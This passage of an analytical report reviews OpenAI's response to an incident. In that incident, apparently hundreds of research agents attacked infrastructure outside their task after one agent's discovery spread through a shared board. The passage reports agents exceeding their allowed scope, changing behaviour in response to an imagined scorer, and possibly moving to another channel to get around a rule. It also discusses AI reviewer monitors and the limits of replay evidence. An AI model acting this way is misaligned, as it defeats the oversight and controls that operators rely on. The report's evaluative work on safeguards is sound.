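| Policy | No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work, with two independent layers of network controls | None |
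| Acting | Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and new tools will stop whole categories of tests | None |

The new pausing rule addresses the mistake of 27 June most directly. Staff who are unsure must now stop the activity. In June, the run continued because nobody judged it serious enough to stop. The rule will be hard to maintain if false alarms are common, and the report does not give a false-alarm rate.

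OpenAI also tested safeguards that it already uses in its products. An AI reviewer that checks agents' riskier actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tried it on. In another preliminary experiment, the instructions and software from its products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task by a factor of more than 100. If the number of attackers fell in proportion, about seven of the 700 would remain. That could still be serious, because a single agent's discovery drew hundreds of others into the attack. However, a board with so few users might never have become useful to them.

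All of this evidence is from OpenAI, and much of it comes from replaying known events. OpenAI's researchers already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

A replay also assumes that the agents would have behaved the same way with a monitor in place. These agents changed their behaviour because of a scorer they only imagined, so they might well have reacted to a real monitor too. The same objection applies to any claim that a different architecture would have prevented the attack. For example, a rule against reading other agents' entries would have applied to the board in May, but the agents might have moved to another channel, as they did in July. OpenAI plans to have its own models regularly attack its research environments to find weaknesses. Those exercises would provide better evidence than a replay, especially if the attacking agents can learn from being blocked.
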